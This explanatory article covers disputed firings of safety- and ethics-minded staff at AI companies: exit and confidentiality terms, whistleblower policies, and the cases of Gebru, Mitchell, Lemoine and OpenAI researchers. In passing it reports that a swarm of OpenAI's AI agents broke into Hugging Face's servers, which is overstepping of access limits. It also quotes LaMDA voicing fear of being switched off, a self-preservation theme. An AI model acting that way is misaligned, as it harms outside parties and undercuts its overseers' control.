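# Firings of safety-concerned staff at AI companies and the disputes over why they were fired

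## Firing, resigning and confidentiality rules at AI companies

Since 2020, several AI companies have fired employees who had raised concerns about safety, security or ethics. In most of these cases, the company and the employee give different reasons for the firing. In the spring of 2024, for example, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for what it called a leak. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had only sent some safety ideas to three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had told him he would have received only a warning if not for his earlier memo to the board about the company's weak security. An OpenAI spokesperson said the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story republished by The Star.

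### At-will employment and the ways a job ends

American law on firing is unusually permissive. Under at-will employment, an employer can end a job at any time, for any reason or none, and the employee can leave on the same terms. According to *The At-Will Presumption*, by the National Conference of State Legislatures, every state except Montana is at-will, while most countries let employers dismiss people only for cause. In California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters, Section 2922 of the Labor Code (2024) lets either side end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other, and does not require the employer to give a reason.

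Some reasons for firing someone are still illegal. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* lists discrimination, retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe practices, and punishment for refusing to break the law. This helps explain why companies usually have a reason ready even when they aren't required to give one. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone does not protect them against most wrongful-termination suits or complaints of retaliation. If the employer keeps silent, a court hears only the employee's explanation. So a company has good cause to settle on its reason before the dismissal, and its lawyers have probably read the wording. The public therefore tends to get a sentence or two drafted with a lawsuit in mind. The stated reason may still be true, and a company's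 silence about the details proves little either way.

Some departures fall between dismissal and resignation. An employee who is told to resign or be fired does not resign freely. An employer can also make a job so unbearable that the employee quits. Lawyers call the latter constructive discharge, and the law treats it as a dismissal if the employee can prove it, which is hard. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2510. "Constructive Discharge" Explained* (2025), a jury instruction, the employee must show that the employer deliberately created or knowingly permitted conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had no reasonable alternative to resigning, and that she resigned because of them. The Ninth Circuit's *10.15 Civil Rights—Title VII—"Constructive Discharge" Defined*, the federal version for discrimination cases, also requires intolerable conditions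 but has no express requirement about the employer's intent or knowledge.

Losing faith in the company's plans falls well short of that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in the ordinary sense in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build very capable AI responsibly, as he explained in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8*.

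### What staff sign, and why equity matters

New staff at these companies sign a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share company secrets during or after their employment. When they leave, the company may offer them a separation agreement, which typically gives them money or another benefit in return for a promise not to sue. It may also include a non-disparagement clause, in which they agree not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement alone allows a former employee to call the chief executive reckless as long as she reveals no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause forbids this even if every fact behind her opinion is true and already public.

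Confidentiality agreements also make complaints hard for outsiders to assess, because they can't tell whether a critic has no more details or isn't allowed to share them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. The newsletter Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found that the accusations gave few specifics and suggested that agreements with their employers may have stopped the signers from saying more.

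The pressure to sign a separation agreement comes from equity, the shares or share-like units that make up much of the pay at AI companies. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's property, in portions over several years, and usually none vests before a first date known as the cliff. Aschenbrenner had almost reached his cliff when OpenAI fired him. He told Patel that the company still offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed its exit papers, and that he refused. Since he did not yet own any of it, the offer resembled ordinary severance, a payment in return for a promise.

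Vested equity is pay for work already done, so a threat to take it back is especially harsh. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's paperwork and messages made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed a non-disparagement clause. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he did not sign. Few people could make that choice lightly if the equity was most of what they owned. OpenAI could also put pressure on people without cancelling their equity. Its shares did not trade on any stock exchange, so excluding someone from the sales it organised could make their units nearly worthless to them.

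### OpenAI's exit terms become public

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreement OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that day, it barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a later post, dates the terms to 2017 at the latest and adds that signers took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation.

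Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the reply, which the blog Pixel Envy quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then obtained documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, and Gizmodo, in *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, took them as a sign that he did know. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since chief executives sometimes sign documents without reading them. The documents do show that the terms went through senior executives and not only the HR department.

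On 23 May OpenAI backed down and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision was mutual if the company had also promised not to disparage the leaver. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Zvi objected that a company which says it does not intend to enforce a clause has not revoked it. In the statement Bloomberg printed, OpenAI did say it would release people, though the exception left an unknown number under the old terms.

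Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, also used non-disparagement clauses. It also removed them from its standard agreements, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

A separate complaint concerned what staff could tell the government. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, PYMNTS quoted the company as saying that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures. The confidentiality agreements stayed in force, and they matter far more in the cases that follow than the clauses OpenAI gave up.

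### Where an employee can take a concern

The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), in its version of 12 January 2026, allows employees to raise concerns internally with their manager, HR, the legal or compliance department, or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that dates from April 2024. What happens next depends on the kind of concern. If an employee reports misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy or a danger to health and safety at work, investigators gather documents and interview people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring special circumstances, to send the employee an update within 30 days.

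Concerns that a model is unsafe get less formal treatment. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy states that this is not a formal investigation and warns that employees may not like the outcome. This approach is defensible because experts disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, but an employee who is overruled and later loses her job may have no finding on whether her concern was valid.

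OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and other public authorities without telling the company first. It mentions the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. Drew noted in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that laws including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act back some of these promises. How much these laws protect an employee depends on what the employee reports and to whom.

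The policy gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. In announcing the revised text, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make legally protected disclosures. An appendix for the European Union is somewhat more generous, acknowledging that EU law may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances, for instance when an earlier report led to no proper action in time or when the danger to the public is imminent.

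Outside evaluators, independent organisations that a developer lets examine its models or its accidents, don't fit neatly into any of these categories. One of them is METR, which OpenAI brought in after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn, said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The outside authorities in OpenAI's policy are public bodies, and METR is a private nonprofit. An employee who talks to METR therefore relies on the company's permission, and the employee and the company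 may later disagree about what that permission covered.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, though AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 version and was partly judging how well the company had taken its advice. Anthropic names three main channels for safety concerns and promises confidentiality to those who use them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Only the individual cases give evidence of whether a company keeps such promises when an employee becomes a nuisance.

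### Retaliation, pretext and mixed motive

Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern or reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI's policy forbids it and counts isolating an employee or reducing their responsibilities as retaliation, but not honest feedback or performance management. A pretext is a stated reason that is false or that hides the employer's real reason. In a mixed-motive dismissal, the employee did break a rule, but the employer's hostility to their criticism also contributed to the firing.

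Suppose Dana, an engineer at an imaginary company, writes to the board that a model went on sale before the safety team had finished its tests. A week later she emails a test report to her private account to read at home, which the rules forbid. The company fires her and cites the email. If it fires everyone who does this, and the manager who decided her case had never heard of her letter, then she was fired for breaking the rule. If half the office sends files home and nobody minds, and her boss searched her account for something to use against her, then the email is a pretext and the firing is retaliation, even though Dana did send it. If the company would have given anyone else a warning, but her boss, still angry about the letter, chose dismissal, then the firing had a mixed motive. The company's statement and Dana's denial could be the same in all three cases.

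The two statements seldom contain the facts needed to tell these apart in a real case. Those facts include what the concern was, whom the employee told, what reason the company gave, and whether it gave the employee and the public the same reason. It also matters what the employee admits. An employee who concedes that she sent the document is disputing only whether sending it broke a rule and whether that is why she lost her job. Readers also need to know what proof each side has shown and whether anyone outside the dispute, such as a court, a regulator or a reporter who has the documents, has tested it.

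## Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020: was she fired or did she resign?

Timnit Gebru and Google agree on most of what happened in the two weeks before her job there ended on 2 December 2020, but they disagree about whether she resigned. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who studied the social harms of AI. Gebru was known for a study of how badly facial recognition worked on darker-skinned women, and she was one of very few Black women in Google's research division. Her complaints were about AI ethics, the freedom to publish research, and the company's treatment of women and Black employees. Unlike some of the people in later cases, she was not warning of an AI catastrophe.

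### The paper on large language models

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, the systems that now run chatbots. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and a graduate student, as Simonite (2021) recounted in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because, in their view, these models repeat likely strings of words without understanding them.

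Bender gave a copy of the draft to reporters, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft's four main concerns. Training took a lot of electricity. An earlier estimate cited in the draft found that one elaborate way of building a single model would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. The training text was too vast for anyone to document, so nobody could check it properly for racism and other abuse. Companies were putting their effort into models that manipulate language well, at the expense of research on models that might understand it. Finally, fluent text could mislead people, as when Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

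Google had some reason to care about the paper, because its own language model, BERT, helped power its search engine and the paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times. But the paper contained no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring. Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft that October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it.

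### From the internal review to the last day

Google's researchers need the company's approval before they submit a paper to a conference. Gebru asked for approval on 7 October and got it a day later, according to Vice. On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president and Gebru's manager's boss, called her to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

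Gebru asked what was wrong with the paper. Kacholia had given Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the faults and told him to read it to her but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the unnamed reviewers suggested no specific edits. They complained that the authors handled some topics "casually" and made the technology look too bleak, and they claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page answer and asked for a conversation. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the names.

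The next day Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. The other went to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list inside Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. Platformer published the full text of that email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru described the order to retract the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, since leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them. She suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside, and gave the Congressional Black Caucus as an example.

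Kacholia replied on 2 December. Gebru posted the reply on Twitter, and Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reprinted it. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to two of the conditions and respected Gebru's decision to leave as a result. But she added that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of the message to the mailing list showed behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". She said Google was therefore accepting the resignation, effective that day. Gebru was on holiday in Texas and first heard of it from a member of her team, who messaged to ask whether she had resigned.

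### Where the two accounts part

Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff the next morning, which Platformer also printed. Gebru gave hers on Twitter and in interviews.

| | Google (Dean and Kacholia) | Gebru | What both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the paper | The authors gave one day's notice, when Google requires two weeks, and submitted without waiting for the reviewers | She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and they raised no objection for two months | The paper had an approval when it went to the conference, and managers objected afterwards |
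| Quality of the paper | It left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased | She had consulted more than 30 researchers and was ready to revise | Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed |
| Her conditions | She demanded the identity of everyone consulted and their exact feedback | She asked for "simple conditions" and said she would respond after her holiday | She set conditions for staying, and Google refused them |
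| Leaving | She decided to resign, and Google accepted | She had not resigned | She raised the possibility of leaving and had not fixed a date |
| Email to the mailing list | It was unfit for a manager, and it told hundreds of people to stop work on diversity programmes | Google fired her for it | She sent it, and Kacholia cited it as the reason for ending the job that day |

Dean's point about notice is accurate but doesn't explain much. Members of Gebru's team published figures from Google's internal review system, and Vice reported that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. The figures come from her allies, but those allies had access to the data, and Google did not immediately respond to Vice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature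 review. If that was usual, Google held this paper to a standard it did not apply to others.

The complaint about missing research is weaker still. The draft did discuss some of the work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though its authors thought that work insufficient, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Authors normally answer a complaint about citations by adding some. Dean softened the charge within days. According to O'Brien of the Associated Press, he said the paper made valid points but had gaps that kept Google from being "comfortable putting Google affiliation on it". This fits Kacholia's order better than Dean's first explanation did, because the same paper could have appeared with the same gaps if the Google names were removed. So Google was probably protecting its name more than the standard of scholarship. A company is entitled to do that, but it's awkward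 to admit to researchers hired to study the faults of its technology.

Dean's summary of Gebru's email to the mailing list is rather loose. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents and to press for accountability, which is narrower than telling them to drop diversity work. Still, she was a manager and had told a large group of staff that talking to their leaders was useless and that outsiders might do better. Many employers would have objected to that, even if few would have ended her employment the next day.

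### Why "resigned" or "fired" matters

Gebru had lost access to her work account and could not post the email in which she set her conditions, so most outsiders have had to rely on descriptions of it, which nearly match. Dean wrote that she would leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused, while Alabama Public Radio, in an NPR story, reported that she would talk to her manager about "a last date". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether such a message counts as a resignation.

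Google had some reason to treat Gebru's message as a resignation, since she had said she would leave if the company refused her conditions, and it refused them. But a person who threatens to leave may still change her mind or negotiate, and Gebru expected to talk when she returned from holiday. Bengio, who would have had to work out a leaving date with her, knew of no resignation. Even if her message was a resignation, it was for a later date that she would help choose. Kacholia decided that she would leave that same day, and gave a separate reason for the decision.

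Vice reported that California law treats a worker as fired if she says she will resign on a certain date and the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru doesn't quite fit that description because she had given no date, but this does little to help Google, since it means she had gone less far towards resigning than the worker in the rule. It seems fair to say that Google ended her employment on 2 December, and that her threat to leave gave it the opportunity. Nobody can know whether she would have left anyway.

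Gebru first tweeted that Dean had fired her for the email, then clarified that nobody had explicitly told her she was fired, according to *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*, a CNN story carried by KTVZ. Her team said Google had "resignated" her, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021).

Whether Gebru resigned or was fired affects what each side has to explain. If she resigned, Google needs no reason for her departure, and she would have to argue constructive discharge before she could treat it as a dismissal. If Google fired her, people can ask why. The written reason was an email in which she accused Google of censoring her research and mistreating women. Google could answer that it objected to how she complained and to whom. It would then have to show that it would have treated another manager the same way for an equally blunt email about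 something else, and it has published no evidence of that.

Her supporters said the email was a pretext and the paper was the real cause. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why managers removed her so quickly when she resisted. Some people at Google told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI thought Gebru was intruding on their work. After she left, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and cut its references to Google's own technology. This suggests that the company was nervous about the subject no matter who wrote about it.

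Gebru had also been in conflict with her managers before. She had challenged Dean over the treatment of women, and after she and a colleague reported a man for harassment, they had to hire lawyers before Google would defend them against his defamation claim. An anonymous Google researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Google said it kept the reviewers' comments from her because managers feared she would spread them around the company. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think her departure was only about the paper and was still trying to work out what had happened. This evidence fits a mixed motive, in which managers disliked both the email and her long run of earlier criticism, at least as well as it fits a pure pretext.

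### The petition and Google's inquiry

Google employees started an open letter that called her departure "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation. DatacenterDynamics counted 415 Google employees and 521 outside supporters among the early signers. By 1 February 2021 the letter had just under 7,000 signatures, 2,695 of them from Google employees, according to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). Few signers can have known how Kacholia and Dean reached their decision, so the numbers are better evidence that staff distrusted Google's explanation than that it was false. Gebru's team separately asked for her reinstatement. They also asked for Kacholia to be removed from their chain of command, as Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*.

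Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff on 9 December for the doubts Gebru's departure had raised and promised a review of what led to it. ClickOnDetroit (2020) noted that he called the departure neither a firing nor a resignation. Gebru replied that he was sorry for how it had played out but not for what Google had done to her, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020).

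The review ended on 19 February 2021, and Google declined to say what it had found. In a memo obtained by Axios (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021), Dean wrote that the company should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity" and apologised for that. He announced that the pay of vice presidents and above would depend partly on diversity goals, HR would follow new procedures for sensitive departures, and Google would streamline its approval of papers and hire more people to work on keeping staff. Gebru said Google had fired her for asking for things and now proposed to do some of them, without holding anyone accountable.

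Researchers got less of what they wanted on publication. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The process became clearer, but people with an interest in the products gained more say over it. Because the findings stayed private, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators thought Google had fired Gebru, or whether they considered the question.

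Gebru later founded a research institute with more than $3.7 million from foundations. AIWI records that she also faced a campaign of online abuse. The paper appeared in 2021 and became a standard reference. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, a 2025 paper, uses the affair as its case study of responsible AI work inside a for-profit company.

People return to the case partly because it came first and partly because much of the argument has recurred in later ones. An employee criticises the company, the company cites the employee's conduct as the reason for the departure, and the public has to judge the decision without seeing the internal details. Unlike in most later cases, Google did not accuse Gebru of leaking anything. It did accuse Mitchell, who had been searching her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and fired her on the day the review ended.

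## Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine at Google, 2021 and 2022

Within twenty months of Gebru's departure, Google fired two more people who worked on responsible AI, citing its security rules both times. Google said Margaret Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company, but it is still unclear what the files were. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that a Google chatbot had become sentient, openly argued his case to people outside the company.

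### Mitchell's search and the locked account

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and started the Ethical AI team the next year. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that after Gebru left, Mitchell tried to repair the damage and wrote an apology for Jeff Dean to deliver. She also collected evidence and publicly criticised the company. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that she had pinned a link on her Twitter account to a document in which she blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's firing.

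On Tuesday 19 January 2021, Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working. Google confirmed to Axios that it had locked the account (*Scoop*, 2021). It said its security systems lock accounts automatically when an employee triggers a rule about sensitive data, and that Mitchell's account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". In security jargon, exfiltrating data means moving it out of a system without permission. An unnamed source told Axios that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

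Google fired her a month later, on 19 February. This time it described the files but did not say how many there were. It said she had broken the code of conduct and the security policies several times, and had taken "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". According to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, the company said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee. A research director and a company lawyer told her team about the firing at a short-notice meeting, and a person familiar with the matter said they explained little.

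Reporters agree about the purpose of the search but not its details. Kahn attributes the account of the automated search to Mitchell. Simonite's sources inside Google said her script retrieved notes she had kept in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Bloomberg's source said Mitchell was sending emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other addresses. Bloomberg's version matters most because many employers forbid employees to copy work emails to a private account, though few would mind them searching their own mailboxes.

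Google and Mitchell's supporters could be describing some of the same files. Emails between two managers about harassment and discrimination probably name the colleagues who complained and the people they complained about. Google could truthfully call such emails other employees' private data even if they were also Mitchell's evidence. The "business-sensitive documents" are harder to explain this way. Thousands of files also seems like a lot for one person's notes and correspondence, though a script can collect far more than its author needs. Google has not published a list of the files, so outsiders can't tell whether she took product secrets or disorganized records of her own complaints.

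Mitchell has said little in public about the files. On the day she was fired, she declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond saying she was "confused and hurting". Simonite quotes a press release in which her lawyers said Google had fired her after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google". That describes the order of events accurately, whether or not she also broke the rules. The files did not come up in a long interview the next year, The Good Robot's *Margaret Mitchell on Large Language Models and Misogyny in Tech* (2022), in which she blamed the trouble over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on misogyny and on colleagues who wanted to protect their territory and their promotions.

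Mitchell had an understandable reason to want copies. She had watched Gebru lose her account overnight, which left Gebru unable to produce the email at the centre of her dispute. Anyone who expected a discrimination case would have wanted to keep the evidence where Google could not cut off access to it. This may excuse what Mitchell did, but it doesn't mean Google's rules allowed it.

### Why Google fired Mitchell

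The timing gives Google's explanation some support. Mitchell had been defending Gebru for about seven weeks when she began moving files and lost access to her account. If the lock was automatic, as Google says, her criticism did not cause it.

Some of the people who decided to fire Mitchell had reason to be tired of her. At a lunch in late 2018, she and Gebru gave Dean a long list of complaints about harassment and the treatment of women. Mitchell told him she had been denied a promotion because of vague complaints to HR about her personality. She has said an HR representative called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional, though Google told Bloomberg it had found no evidence that anyone in HR used those words. Shortly before the investigation, she wrote to Google that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". On the day her lock-out became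 public, she mocked a meeting that Sundar Pichai was planning with leaders of historically Black colleges.

Mitchell's union, the Alphabet Workers Union, complained in *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) that Google had accused her publicly while it was still investigating, though it usually refuses to comment on personnel matters. The complaint was fair, because Google told a reporter about the thousands of files a month before it announced any findings. Google may only have wanted to prevent suspicion that it was punishing another critic, but after accusing her publicly, its managers would have found it awkward to give her only a warning.

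Google had cited data security before, when it fired four engineers in November 2019, according to Silicon UK. Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* that the US labour board alleged Google had really fired one of them, Laurence Berland, for workplace activism, and that the company settled with him privately. The settlement does not prove that Google used its security rules as a pretext for firing Berland, and it is even weaker evidence that Google did so with Mitchell.

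### Lemoine and the LaMDA chatbot

Mitchell used to send new colleagues who were interested in ethics to Lemoine and call him "Google's conscience", she told Tiku (2022) for *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, the Washington Post article that made him famous. He had spent most of his seven years at Google on search and personalisation before moving to its Responsible AI group. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful speech. When he talked to it about religion, it produced remarks about its own rights and personhood, and he decided to press further.

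Lemoine was also an ordained Christian mystic priest. He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. In April 2022 he sent senior executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", with extracts from his conversations with the chatbot. In one, the chatbot described a deep fear of being turned off, which it compared to death. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and rejected it.

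Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He later said that LaMDA had asked for the lawyer and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). He also told the New York Times that he had given documents to a US senator's office the day before his suspension. He said the documents showed that Google and its technology discriminated on religious grounds.

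On 6 June 2022, Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed a mailing list of 200 people under the subject "LaMDA is sentient" and asked them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away, but nobody answered.

The Post published its story on Saturday 11 June, and Lemoine released his "interview" with the chatbot the same day, according to Ars Technica (2022). Google had already suspended him by then, so publishing the transcript cannot explain the suspension, although some reports, including Lodewick's, say the suspension came afterwards. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* gives the lawyer and the contact with Congress as the grounds. Tiku is more careful and writes only that the leave followed them. The reason for the suspension matters because talking to a congressional committee about misconduct is much more defensible than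 publishing an employer's research material.

Google fired Lemoine on 22 July 2022. In its statement, the company called his claims about LaMDA wholly unfounded and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, including the duty to protect product information. By then he had published the transcript and given several interviews, which probably also counted against him.

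### Whether Lemoine was right

Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told the Post in June that a team of ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, "and lots of evidence against it". Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Researchers pointed out that a language model learns to continue text from a vast amount of human writing, which includes plenty of talk about fear, death and the soul, so it can produce such talk whether or not it feels anything.

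Tiku tried LaMDA and asked whether it thought of itself as a person. It replied that it thought of itself as a dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. She tried again, phrasing her questions as he advised, and the conversation flowed. His explanation seriously weakens his own case, because if LaMDA's answers depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, its talk of rights and fear in his sessions was no better evidence than its denial in hers. That removes most of his grounds for thinking that LaMDA had experiences, though it does not prove that it had none. Lemoine still held his view when Futurism interviewed him later.

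Lemoine also had concerns that were much less strange than his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Fortune (2022) reported that after he was fired, he said the chatbot held discriminatory views about some races and religions, and that the engineers building such systems were blind to these problems because so few of them had ever been poor or lived in communities of colour. Google had assigned him to look for this kind of bias, and had said it was taking a restrained approach to LaMDA because of concerns about fairness and accuracy. The sentience claim made the headlines, and people who dismissed him over it had little reason to ask whether he was right about the bias.

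### The two cases compared

| | Mitchell | Lemoine |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employee admit the act? | She reportedly acknowledged the automated search. She has not publicly accepted Google's description of the files | Largely. He published the transcript under his own name and spoke openly about his contacts with outsiders |
| Was the material sensitive? | Google says it included business documents and colleagues' private data. Other accounts mention only notes and emails about discrimination | Partly. LaMDA was an unreleased research system, but Google had already published a paper about it |
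| Who received it? | "Multiple external accounts", at least one of them reportedly her own | A lawyer, congressional staff and, by his account, a senator's office, then the press and the public |
| Was the concern right? | Her complaint about Gebru's treatment remains disputed. Her warning that fluent text misleads people has held up well | Almost certainly wrong about sentience. His complaints about bias and discrimination are a separate matter |

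Lemoine's transcript was less obviously sensitive than Google's statement suggests. Two days before Lemoine released it, the Economist published an article by Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, with extracts from his own conversations with LaMDA. He wrote that he had felt the ground shift under his feet. Google had presumably approved that article, whereas Lemoine, an engineer, was not allowed to publish what the chatbot produced. A company is entitled to decide who speaks about its unreleased products, but the case against Lemoine depends more on his lack of permission than on any great secret in the transcript.

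How to judge Mitchell's conduct could depend on who owned the outside accounts that received the files, and Google did not identify the owners in its statements. If every account belonged to her or her lawyer, she had made a private copy for a dispute with her employer, but if some belonged to reporters or a rival company, she had leaked the files.

The cases are also connected by Gebru and Mitchell's paper, which Google had tried to keep its name off. They had warned in it that people would see a mind behind fluent text. In June 2022 they wrote in the Post that Lemoine's claim was what they had predicted, according to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022). Mitchell had read a shortened version of his document and seen only a computer program. Lemoine was wrong about the chatbot, but his mistake was good evidence for their warning.

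### Truth, breach and motive

Mitchell could be right about language models, and about how Google treated Gebru, and still have broken Google's security rules by sending confidential files to a private account. Her supporters sometimes argue as though the quality of her research disproved the charge. People can easily make the opposite mistake with Lemoine and assume that, because his main claim was absurd, Google must have treated him fairly.

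A firing of this kind raises three questions that each need their own evidence: whether the employee's concern was true, whether the employee broke a rule, and why the company fired them. Technical experts can judge a claim about a chatbot, and investigators can judge a claim about discrimination if they have the records. Establishing a breach requires comparing the access logs and files with the wording of the rule. Motive is usually the hardest to establish because it depends on what the decision-makers knew and wanted.

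Almost any combination of answers is possible. An employee with a foolish concern who breaks no rule may still lose her job because her manager is sick of hearing about it. An employee with an important and accurate concern may break a serious rule, and the company may fire her for that alone. She might then have a good moral defence for breaking the rule, since most people would forgive a leak that prevented a disaster, but she would still have broken it.

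The three questions affect each other a little. A company has more reason to silence an employee whose accusation is both damaging and true, so the truth of the concern is some evidence about motive, though weak, because false accusations embarrass companies too. A severe punishment for a trivial breach also suggests that the employer had another reason. The contents of Mitchell's files therefore matter a lot. If they were only her own notes and emails about discrimination, dismissal looks harsh and Google's motive looks worse. If she took confidential product plans, Google might well have fired even an employee who had never criticised it.

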